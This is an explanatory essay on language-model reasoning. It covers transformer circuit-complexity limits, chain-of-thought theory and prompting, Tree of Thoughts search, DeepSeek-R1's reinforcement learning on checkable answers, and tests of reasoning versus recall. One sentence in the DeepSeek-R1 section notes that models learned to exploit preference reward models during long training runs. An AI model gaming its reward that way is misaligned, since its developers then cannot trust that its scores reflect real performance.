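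A poet would probably look for a reversible line before writing anything down. GPT-4 had to commit to each word of the opening as it wrote, so the poem is the critics' best case of the three. But writing from left to right doesn't rule out a good opening. The probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities however texts are chosen, even if a poet composes the last line first. A perfect predictor of successful poems would give a high probability only to openings that also read well backwards. GPT-4 was far from perfect at this, and how much any model could improve depends on how much it can compute in a single pass.

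### How much one pass can compute

As He, Fan and colleagues explain in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a longer input gives a forward pass more positions to process in parallel, but information still passes through no more steps than the model has layers.

Theorists compare the network to a circuit of simple logic gates to find out which problems it can solve with a fixed number of layers. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *LED* (2026), which is about a different kind of language model, gives the standard definitions of the relevant classes. AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. TC0 also allows majority gates, which can count because they check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. In NC1, each gate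 takes only a few inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. AC0 lies within TC0, which lies within NC1.

Two examples show the difference. Suppose someone presses a light switch many times, and we want to know whether the light is now on. The order of the presses doesn't matter, so a TC0 circuit can count them all at once and check whether the number is odd. Now suppose someone swaps five cups around many times, two at a time, and we want to know where each cup ends up. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the earlier ones, so counting isn't enough. An NC1 circuit can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, but this takes more layers as the series gets longer. Nobody has found a method with a fixed number of layers, and most theorists think there is none.

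Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as conjectured, no such transformer can keep track of the cups through arbitrarily long series of swaps, even with ideal weights. Under similar conjectures, it can't always tell whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another, or solve every system of linear equations.

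Transformers may not even be able to solve every problem in TC0. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists the claim that they can't as a conjecture.

These limits don't explain the failures in the "Sparks" paper. Theorists showed in the 1980s that circuits in TC0 can multiply whole numbers of any length, so the theorem leaves open whether some transformer could compute 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 in one pass. The digit puzzle has six digits with nine alternatives each, and one pass could in principle test all 54 possible changes in parallel. A theorem about inputs of growing length can't rule out success on any one small puzzle, since a large enough network could store the answer. GPT-4's mistakes were therefore evidence of what it had learned to do in one pass, which may be much less than one pass allows.

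There was some evidence that GPT-4 had difficulty with long sequences of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal cite one group that found GPT-4 did worse as problems had more layers of dependent steps, and another that found it could not solve reasoning problems inspired by the theory.

### What written steps add

In 2023 Feng and colleagues showed that writing out intermediate steps before the final answer, called a chain of thought, lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve otherwise. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a 2023 proof that also covers dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and storing their results.

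Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how the gain depends on the number of tokens the model may write. In the table, n is the length of the input, and P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
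| About n | Follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the five cups |
| About n² | Decide whether a network of one-way links has a route between two points |
| Any fixed power of n | Everything in P, and nothing outside it |

The cup example shows why about n tokens are enough for such a process. The model writes down the arrangement after every swap. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a single pass can easily work it out, and the text stores the result. A person multiplying 17 × 24 similarly keeps intermediate results in working memory.

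For the general result, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The written text serves as the machine's memory, and attention looks up what the machine last wrote in a given place. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems that a transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens, then

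TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The left side means that a transformer can solve any problem a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps. The right side means that it can't solve any problem for which a Turing machine needs more than about t(n) + log n cells of memory.

A short chain achieves very little by this measure. For an input of a thousand tokens, the logarithm is only about ten, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a problem for which so few steps would help. According to *LED*, a logarithmic number of steps doesn't raise the theoretical limit. At the other extreme, some problems in P need chains that would be impractically long and far exceed GPT-4's context window.

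Li and colleagues proved a similar result by a different method in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They showed that a transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. They also tested transformers on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, including composing permutations and repeatedly squaring a number. Writing out steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

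In 2026 He and colleagues tested what a trained model could do when they removed its written steps. One test was a variant of the cup problem, using the 60 arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Small transformers that had learned to write the running result after each move solved the problem at every length from 8 moves to 128. When the researchers erased that text just before the final answer, the same models did no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. Models that wrote no running results did well on short series, but their accuracy fell sharply as the series grew. Those with more layers could handle longer series before this happened.

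He and colleagues proved that replacing the chain of reasoning with filler, or with a repetition of the question, can't take a model beyond what shallow circuits can do. The content of the tokens therefore matters as well as their number, because they have to build on one another.

The same researchers erased the written reasoning of openly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. This is weaker evidence about the limits of a single pass, because nobody knows how well the best possible one-pass model would do on these problems. A model trained to rely on its written reasoning may also do worse without it than one trained to answer at once. GPT-4 got 88 per cent of Hagendorff and colleagues' trick sums right with no written steps, so how much accuracy a model loses without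 them depends on the problem.

### What the proofs assume

All these theorems describe an idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of its numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to keep track of positions. Their proofs of what the transformer can do with written steps also assume a simplified form of attention, in which each token attends only to earlier tokens and not to itself, and a slight change to how each layer rescales its input. The proofs of the limits don't need these extra assumptions.

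Small changes to the theoretical model can change the limits. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews work that places transformers within AC0 if their attention selects single positions instead of averaging over several. Li and colleagues found the same limit for ordinary attention if the precision is constant. Real models use a fixed number of bits for each number, but they also have a fixed context window, so neither idealisation matches them exactly.

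With constant precision, writing out the steps certainly makes a transformer more capable. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 is smaller than TC0, and the light switch problem is in TC0 but not in AC0. A constant-precision transformer can't tell at once whether the light is on for every number of presses, but it can if it writes down the light's state after each press.

For the more generous kind of transformer, the advantage still depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, which no one had proved by late 2026. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) calls it a central open problem to prove that some explicit function needs more than a polynomial number of gates in TC0, and adds that strong bounds are missing even for circuits three layers deep. *Every Layer Counts* (August 2026) says it is still unknown whether threshold circuits whose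 depth grows as a power of the input's length can do more than circuits of constant depth. The claim that no single pass can beat guessing on the five-object problem must rest on the same conjecture, because a shallow circuit could solve the problem if TC0 and NC1 were equal.

AI's rapid progress in mathematics had not changed this. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, whose circuits may be much more powerful. P versus NP was also still open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow wrote that a proof that P and NP differ would have to show that every set of neural network weights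 fails on some problem, and that every other efficient method fails as well. Proofs about TC0 face a smaller version of the same difficulty.

The premise that some problems need more steps than one pass provides is reasonable, since few theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to be equal. But it is still a conjecture, though a well-supported one, and critics overstate it when they present it as a mathematical fact about language models.

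The positive theorems show that weights exist with which a transformer could use its written steps properly, but they don't show whether training on web pages will find those weights. GPT-4 could have had every capacity in the table in principle and still have been bad at using the steps it wrote.

### Mistakes that stay in the text

Bubeck's account of the digit puzzle suggests that GPT-4 was often bad at this. He told Microsoft Research that "the failure becomes part of its truth", meaning that once GPT-4 had named the wrong digit, it kept defending the choice.

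One likely reason is that authors usually correct their mistakes before they publish, so the training text rarely contains a wrong statement followed by a retraction and a second attempt. A model trained on such text will tend to continue a wrong statement with an argument for it. The model's design doesn't require this, because a network that can assign a high probability to "so the answer is" can also assign one to "that is wrong, so try the next digit".

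A model can't erase what it has written, but it can correct itself, as people do when they speak, though the text becomes longer and messier. It might write, "Change the 3 to a 4. That gives 595, so no." The failed trial stays in the text, where every later pass can use it, and it does no harm because the model has not yet given its final answer. The model needs the ability to erase only when its first attempt must also be its final answer, as with the poem when the user wants to see nothing else.

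A reader of Newport's essay objected in a comment that the system does loop, through the text it has written, and that users could already ask ChatGPT to write a plan and then carry it out. The reader added that developers could give a model a command to replace its last few tokens, so that it could abandon an unpromising start. Another commenter replied that this would be terribly inefficient and that separate planning programs would work better. Newport also expected progress from combining language models with such programs. These may be good engineering arguments, but they don't show that a language model can't plan by looping through its own text.

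Not every language model has to write from left to right. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens over several rounds, and *LED* tries to improve them by letting them edit their text.

### LeCun's calculation

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned the worry about early mistakes into a calculation, which he presented in talks from 2023 on. Suppose that every token has the same probability e of taking the answer off the path to any correct one, that these errors are independent of each other, and that there is no way back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

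P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 500 tokens the figure is about 0.7 per cent. The chance of success halves roughly every 69 tokens, or about 50 English words. To get a 500-token answer right nine times out of ten, the model would need an error rate of no more than one token in about 4,700. LeCun concluded that the problem was built into autoregressive models and that fixing it would take a major redesign.

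The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. Most tokens in an answer, such as those that finish a common phrase, are nearly certain given the earlier ones, and only a few involve a real decision. If a 500-token answer contains ten decisions, each with a 1 per cent risk of error, and the other tokens carry no risk, the model gets the answer right about 90 per cent of the time.

Errors also come in clusters. Suppose a model writes ten answers of 500 tokens each. Nine have no errors, but in the tenth an early slip leads to 50 wrong tokens. On average, 1 per cent of the tokens are wrong, as in LeCun's example, yet nine of the ten answers are correct. Bubeck's description of GPT-4 defending its mistakes suggests this kind of clustering. Putting a measured average error rate into the formula therefore underestimates the chance of a correct answer.

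The assumption that there is no way back matters even more. Suppose that a model goes wrong with probability 1 per cent at each token, but that once it has gone wrong, it has a 5 per cent chance at each token of noticing and returning to a correct line of reasoning. The probability that it is on the right track then settles at

r / (e + r) = 0.05 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 83 per cent,

where r is the chance of repair. After 100 tokens it is already very close to that value, and it stays there however long the text becomes. With r = 0 the formula gives zero, which is what LeCun's calculation also predicts in the long run.

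The 5 per cent figure is invented, and GPT-4's chance of correcting an error on the digit puzzle seems to have been close to zero. LeCun's calculation fairly describes a model that never corrects itself, and such a model will fail at long tasks unless its errors are extremely rare. But researchers have to measure how often a model notices and corrects its errors, because they can't infer it from the fact that the model writes one token at a time.

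### Generation and training

Bubeck told Microsoft Research that next-word prediction was very limiting "at least at generation time", when the model writes new sentences, and that a system able to plan and revisit its mistakes would have to generate text slightly differently. But he thought next-word prediction might have no limits as a way of training. He hypothesized that OpenAI had given GPT-4 data so varied that the network could make sense of it only by becoming intelligent. He admitted that this was "kind of a crazy sentence" and that it might take decades to find out whether it was true.

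Bubeck supported the idea with an experiment his group had done a year earlier. The researchers trained one network only on systems of linear equations and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three variables, like those in its training data, but failed with four or five. The second could also solve the larger systems. He argued that the varied data had forced the second network to learn more general components that it could recombine. The result is suggestive, since larger systems usually take more steps to solve, but solving linear equations is a much narrower ability than general intelligence.

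His distinction is useful even without the hypothesis. Training to predict the next word affects what a network learns, and may reward it for looking ahead, because the best guess about the next word can depend on what comes later in the text. The procedure for generating text determines how many passes the network makes and how it can use the results. Developers can change that procedure without retraining the network. Bubeck's team changed only the prompt when they told GPT-4 to write out its sums.

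Bubeck also wondered whether people are so different. He said that in conversation he might just be coming up with the next word each time, but that when he did mathematics he felt he was working from a whole plan. The same person apparently does both, and the words come out one by one either way, so an observer can't tell from that how much thought came before them.

The critics' argument therefore holds for a model that has to answer at once, because such a model has a fixed number of steps to compute its first token, and some problems almost certainly need more. When the model may write before it answers, each token it writes adds another pass, and the conclusion no longer follows. The digit puzzle takes six short trials, which would fit in a small part of GPT-4's context window, but at least when Bubeck tried it, GPT-4 tended to name a digit without running them first.

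## How models were given time to reason

In January 2022, more than a year before GPT-4's release, researchers at Google found that changing the prompt could make a language model work through a problem before answering it. Later methods added a program to manage the model's attempts, and from 2024 companies trained models to reason at length without being prompted to. All these methods use extra computation while the model is answering, which researchers call test-time compute.

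### Asking for the steps

Researchers already commonly began prompts with a few solved examples for the model to imitate, each with a question and a bare answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps to each example. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. Instead of giving only the answer, 11, they first wrote that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. They then asked the model about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

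The method helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without it. The gains were largest on problems that took several steps and small or negative on problems that took one.

Two control experiments showed that the reasoning steps helped only if they had useful content and came before the answer. In the first, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character of the equation it needed. This gave it more forward passes but no intermediate results, and it did no better than with ordinary examples. In the second, the model gave its reasoning after the answer, which didn't help either.

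Wei and colleagues also read 100 of the chains of thought written by LaMDA, another Google model. The prompt made the model write out its steps but did not make it check them. Of 50 chains that ended in a correct answer, 48 were sound throughout. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 were nearly right, with a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the other 27 had serious errors.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were not essential. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. They then gave the model the question and its own reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer is", and recorded what it wrote next. The table gives the results for a version of GPT-3 on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

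| What the prompt contained | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Eight examples with worked answers | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The added sentence contains no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do much of it. Kojima and colleagues concluded that large models had untapped abilities. They described the problems as System 2 tasks, on which even very large models had struggled. The sentence did not improve scores on common-sense questions, and on one test the score fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent.

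### Taking a vote

A single chain of thought can still go wrong at any step. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model answer each question 40 times, with enough randomness to make the chains differ. They ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. This raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. PaLM had scored about 18 per cent when the examples in its prompt gave answers without written steps.

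*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a vote can succeed even when most of the chains are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from each other. Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's chains reach the right answer and the rest are spread evenly over seven wrong ones. Of 40 chains, about 12 will agree on the right answer and about 4 on each wrong one. But if half the chains make the same tempting mistake, the vote will usually pick that mistake, and adding chains makes this more certain. A vote would therefore have done little to help GPT-3 on Hagendorff and colleagues' trick sums, where it usually gave the tempting answer. Voting also requires answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

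Voting improves the results without making the model better at finding its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried giving more weight to the chains to which the model assigned higher probabilities, but this made almost no difference because the probabilities were all similar. They inferred that the model could not easily distinguish its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The chains also never interact, and are compared only when a separate program counts their final answers.

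### Searching through partial solutions

Two months after GPT-4's release, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model's token-by-token choices to System 1 and aimed to add a System 2. Its method drew on work from the 1950s by Allen Newell and his colleagues, who described problem-solving as a search through a tree whose branches are the possible next steps.

One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers using each exactly once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Yao and colleagues' program solved such puzzles as follows:

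1. It asked GPT-4 to propose several first steps, and noted which numbers each would leave.
2. It asked GPT-4 three times whether each set of remaining numbers could "surely", "maybe" or "impossibly" make 24.
3. It kept the five most promising sets and dropped the others.
4. It repeated this for the second and third steps.

They tried this and several other methods on 100 puzzles that people find relatively hard.

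| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 writes one chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Up to ten revisions, each after a program reports that the answer is wrong | 27% |
| At least one of 100 chains is correct | 49% |
| Tree search that keeps one option per step | 45% |
| Tree search that keeps five options per step | 74% |

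About 60 per cent of the single chains had already failed after the first step, which was often three words long, such as "4 + 9". This is stronger evidence than the digit puzzle for the critics' point about early commitment, because here GPT-4 wrote out its steps and still failed. But with the same weights, it solved most of the puzzles when it could propose several first steps and judge them before continuing.

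The search also took far more computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 review of such methods, estimates about 70 partial solutions per puzzle and four calls to the model for each, or roughly 280 calls. GPT-4 did only part of the deliberating. It suggested and judged steps, while the researchers decided how to divide up the puzzle and their program stored the alternatives and selected which to drop. Newport had expected progress to come from this kind of combination.

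### Training on answers that a program can check

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the full method, and users saw only a summary of the chain. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, rated R1's reasoning as comparable to that of o1's December version. DeepSeek also explained how it had trained R1. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential" in the field.

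The later, expanded version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1*, describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, began as an ordinary base model, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The training repeated these steps:

1. A short prompt told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards, with markers around each.
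2. The model answered the same question 16 times.
3. A program checked each final answer against the known solution, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. A correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0, with a separate reward for using the markers properly.
4. An algorithm adjusted the weights to make the tokens in the better answers more probable and those in the worse answers less probable.

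Nobody marked the reasoning itself. To decide which answers were better, the algorithm compared each one's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose there are four answers, and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. More generally, if a fraction p of the answers is correct, the formula gives

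√((1 − p) / p) for a correct answer and −√(p / (1 − p)) for an incorrect one.

A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare. The only correct answer among 16 has an advantage of about 3.87, while each of 15 correct answers among 16 has about 0.26. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also makes a faulty step more likely when the answer happens to be right. The method relies on useful steps leading to correct answers more often than faulty ones do, over many thousands of attempts.

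For reasoning problems, Guo and colleagues avoided a reward model of human preferences, like the one OpenAI had used to tune GPT-3, because they had seen models learn to exploit such reward models in long training runs. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* adds that preferences are subjective, while mathematics and programming problems have verifiable answers. DeepSeek still left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify. The method has no comparable way to score essays or advice.

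### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. With a majority vote over 16 answers, it reached 86.7 per cent. Both final scores are well above the human competitors' average.

R1-Zero's chains of thought also grew steadily, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The reward didn't depend on length, but longer chains were more likely to end in correct answers. Training initially cut answers off at 32,768 tokens. When the researchers doubled that limit after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, answer length and scores both jumped.

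The content of the chains changed too. R1-Zero increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In a problem about nested square roots, it broke off its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the original equation. GPT-4, by contrast, had tended to defend its mistakes. A single passage can't show how often such restarts found a real error.

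R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made the second model, R1, in four stages. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, then trained the model on a broader set of examples, and finally used reinforcement learning again.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
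|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human programmers | 80 | 85 | 91 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| ArenaHard, open-ended requests | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 92.3% |

The model that had learned only from readable examples scored 19 points lower on the AIME than R1-Zero, which had seen none. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. The final model did far better on Codeforces than GPT-4, which had scored below the 5th percentile.

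R1's readable style comes from its training examples and is not evidence of a humanlike mind. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning chains to sound conversational, and another model imitated their rewrites to produce more. Guo and colleagues say that R1 uses "I" more often as a result, and warn that this may lead people to trust it too much.

In their shopping experiment, Halimeh and colleagues used a setting that lets developers adjust a current model's reasoning effort from none to high. In a separate check, the higher setting improved the models' results on a standard System 2 task.

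### New ability or better reliability

R1-Zero's gain on the AIME could mean that it had learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it now regularly solved problems the base model could solve only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

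1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a model might have a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt before training. After training, it might solve 60 of them nine times out of ten but no longer be able to solve the other 40.

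| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 60% |

The last row suggests that training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, even though the first row alone makes the trained model look far more capable.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared openly available base models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, the share of training problems it solved in one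 attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share it solved within 256 attempts gradually fell. A base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version solved.

A model that tries often enough may get the right number by faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar in programming, where a model can almost never pass a full set of tests by guessing.

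Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, and adds nothing fundamentally new. The account from Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek is partly consistent with this. They say that the base model had seen many written-out solutions, including some from OpenAI's models that people had posted online, and could already generate plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from. In the version of their paper published in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), they also say that models have substantial potential for complex reasoning after only the first stage of training.

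The advantage formula helps explain the limit. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward is 0 and equals the group mean, so no answer has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to solve this problem. They sampled 256 answers to each question to find the questions a model almost never solved, gave it a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of the borderline ones, and resumed reinforcement learning. They did this three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, success within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

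This shows that reinforcement learning can widen a model's range, but not that it can do so unaided, because a teacher supplied some of the missing ideas. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions could surpass its base model. Cai and colleagues cite studies that challenge them more directly. In some, longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning did widen the range. Others judged the reasoning steps as well as the answer and found real gains in correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result, and their experiments were small compared with what the leading companies can afford.

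New ability and better reliability are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate at each step to 95 per cent, it will complete the solution 36 per cent of the time. The training has taught it no new step, but it can now solve a problem that it would not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts. Even on easier problems, a model that is right once in 256 tries is of little use to someone who can't check the answers.

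### Too much thinking and too little

Deliberating well includes stopping at the right time. Guo and colleagues report that R1 used fewer tokens on simple problems than on complex ones. Effort that rises with difficulty is the first mark of deliberation, but they also found that R1 sometimes reasoned excessively about simple questions. Models can make the opposite mistake by giving up on a hard problem too early or jumping between half-finished approaches.

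The easiest remedy for overlong reasoning is to reward short answers, but this can lower accuracy on hard problems. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. On the AIME, the original model wrote about 14,200 tokens per answer and solved 46 per cent of the problems within three attempts. One method that removed apparently redundant reasoning cut the length to about 8,000 tokens, but the score fell to 36 per cent.

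Shim and colleagues trained the model to decide both whether to reason and for how long. During training, they made it answer directly in half of its attempts and reason first in the other half, so that it would get experience of both. A correct answer earned the usual reward and a bonus. Direct answers got the full bonus, while for reasoned answers it shrank with length, by a factor of

exp(−α × length / usual length),

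where α is 0.9 times the share of attempts in which the original model had solved the problem. For a problem it had always solved, a chain of the usual length kept about 41 per cent of the bonus. For one it had solved a tenth of the time, the chain kept 91 per cent. The model therefore had much less to lose by thinking at length about a hard problem.

After this training, the model's score on the AIME rose from 46 to 56 per cent, with 27.9 per cent fewer tokens. On easier school problems, its score rose from 79 to 86 per cent, but its answers became 78 per cent longer, so the original model had apparently been thinking too little on them. DeepScaleR, which started from the same R1-trained network but had more conventional reinforcement learning on the same problems, scored 58 per cent on the AIME with only about 8,500 tokens. Models could clearly learn when to think, but this experiment doesn't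 show that they need a special reward to do so.

### Whether reasoning models refute the critics

R1 still writes one token at a time, as GPT-4 did, without a separate program to search for solutions. Newport had said that no amount of training would let a language model iterate or truly plan, and LeCun had thought that its errors would accumulate unless researchers redesigned it. But R1-Zero kept the design of an ordinary text predictor and learned to produce long solutions to difficult problems. Under LeCun's assumptions, a solution of 5,000 tokens could succeed 78 per cent of the time only if the model made a fatal error less than once in about 20,000 tokens. More plausibly, R1-Zero sometimes recovered from its errors, as its restarts suggest. If so, the critics were wrong to attribute a habit of GPT-4 to a limit of its design.

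The opposite reading is that the companies accepted the criticism and acted on it. "Sparks of AGI" had suggested that progress might require something beyond next-word prediction, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers fits that description. It rewards a model for being right, whether or not a person would have written the same text. After such training, the model's probabilities are a strategy for reaching correct answers as well as estimates of how a document would continue. The models are also used differently, writing thousands of tokens before giving an answer. Prompting GPT-4 to write out its steps had not been enough for the Game of 24.

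Reasoning models are strong evidence against the claim that a system writing one token at a time can't deliberate, particularly since He and colleagues found that such models did far worse when their written reasoning was erased. But they support the more cautious claim that learning to predict text and then answering immediately was not enough. If Yue and colleagues are right, the critics also underestimated what text prediction had taught the models, because the base models could already produce much of the reasoning and mainly lacked reliability.

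## Tests of whether models reason or recall, plan and correct themselves

Reasoning models solve far more competition problems than GPT-4 did, but a high score can't show whether a model worked out the answers or had seen many similar problems in training. To test this, researchers have changed details that shouldn't affect reasoning, such as how ordinary the answer sounds or what the objects are called. They have also tested models on increasingly long puzzles and asked them to find their own mistakes.

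### Common answers and rare ones

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. Yet McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. They had predicted this difference because a network trained to predict web text should be best at producing text that is common on the web.

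| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | The version of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | The sentence to encode | 21% | 11% |

The wrong answers were often fluent. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, but when the shift was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The 13-letter shift is more than a hundred times as common on the internet as the 12-letter one. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

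Bayes' rule offers one way to understand the cipher errors:

P(message | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | message) × P(message).

How common a message is matters only if the decoder reads the letters imprecisely, because for a perfect decoder the first factor on the right is 1 for the true message and 0 for all others. If the true message fits the letters four times as well as a rival, but the rival is ten times as common, an imprecise decoder will favor the rival by 10 to 4. A person can reject such a guess by checking it letter by letter on paper.

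*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1. The model decoded 92 per cent of the most likely messages and 47 per cent of the least likely. Both scores were much better than GPT-4's, but they were 45 points apart, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

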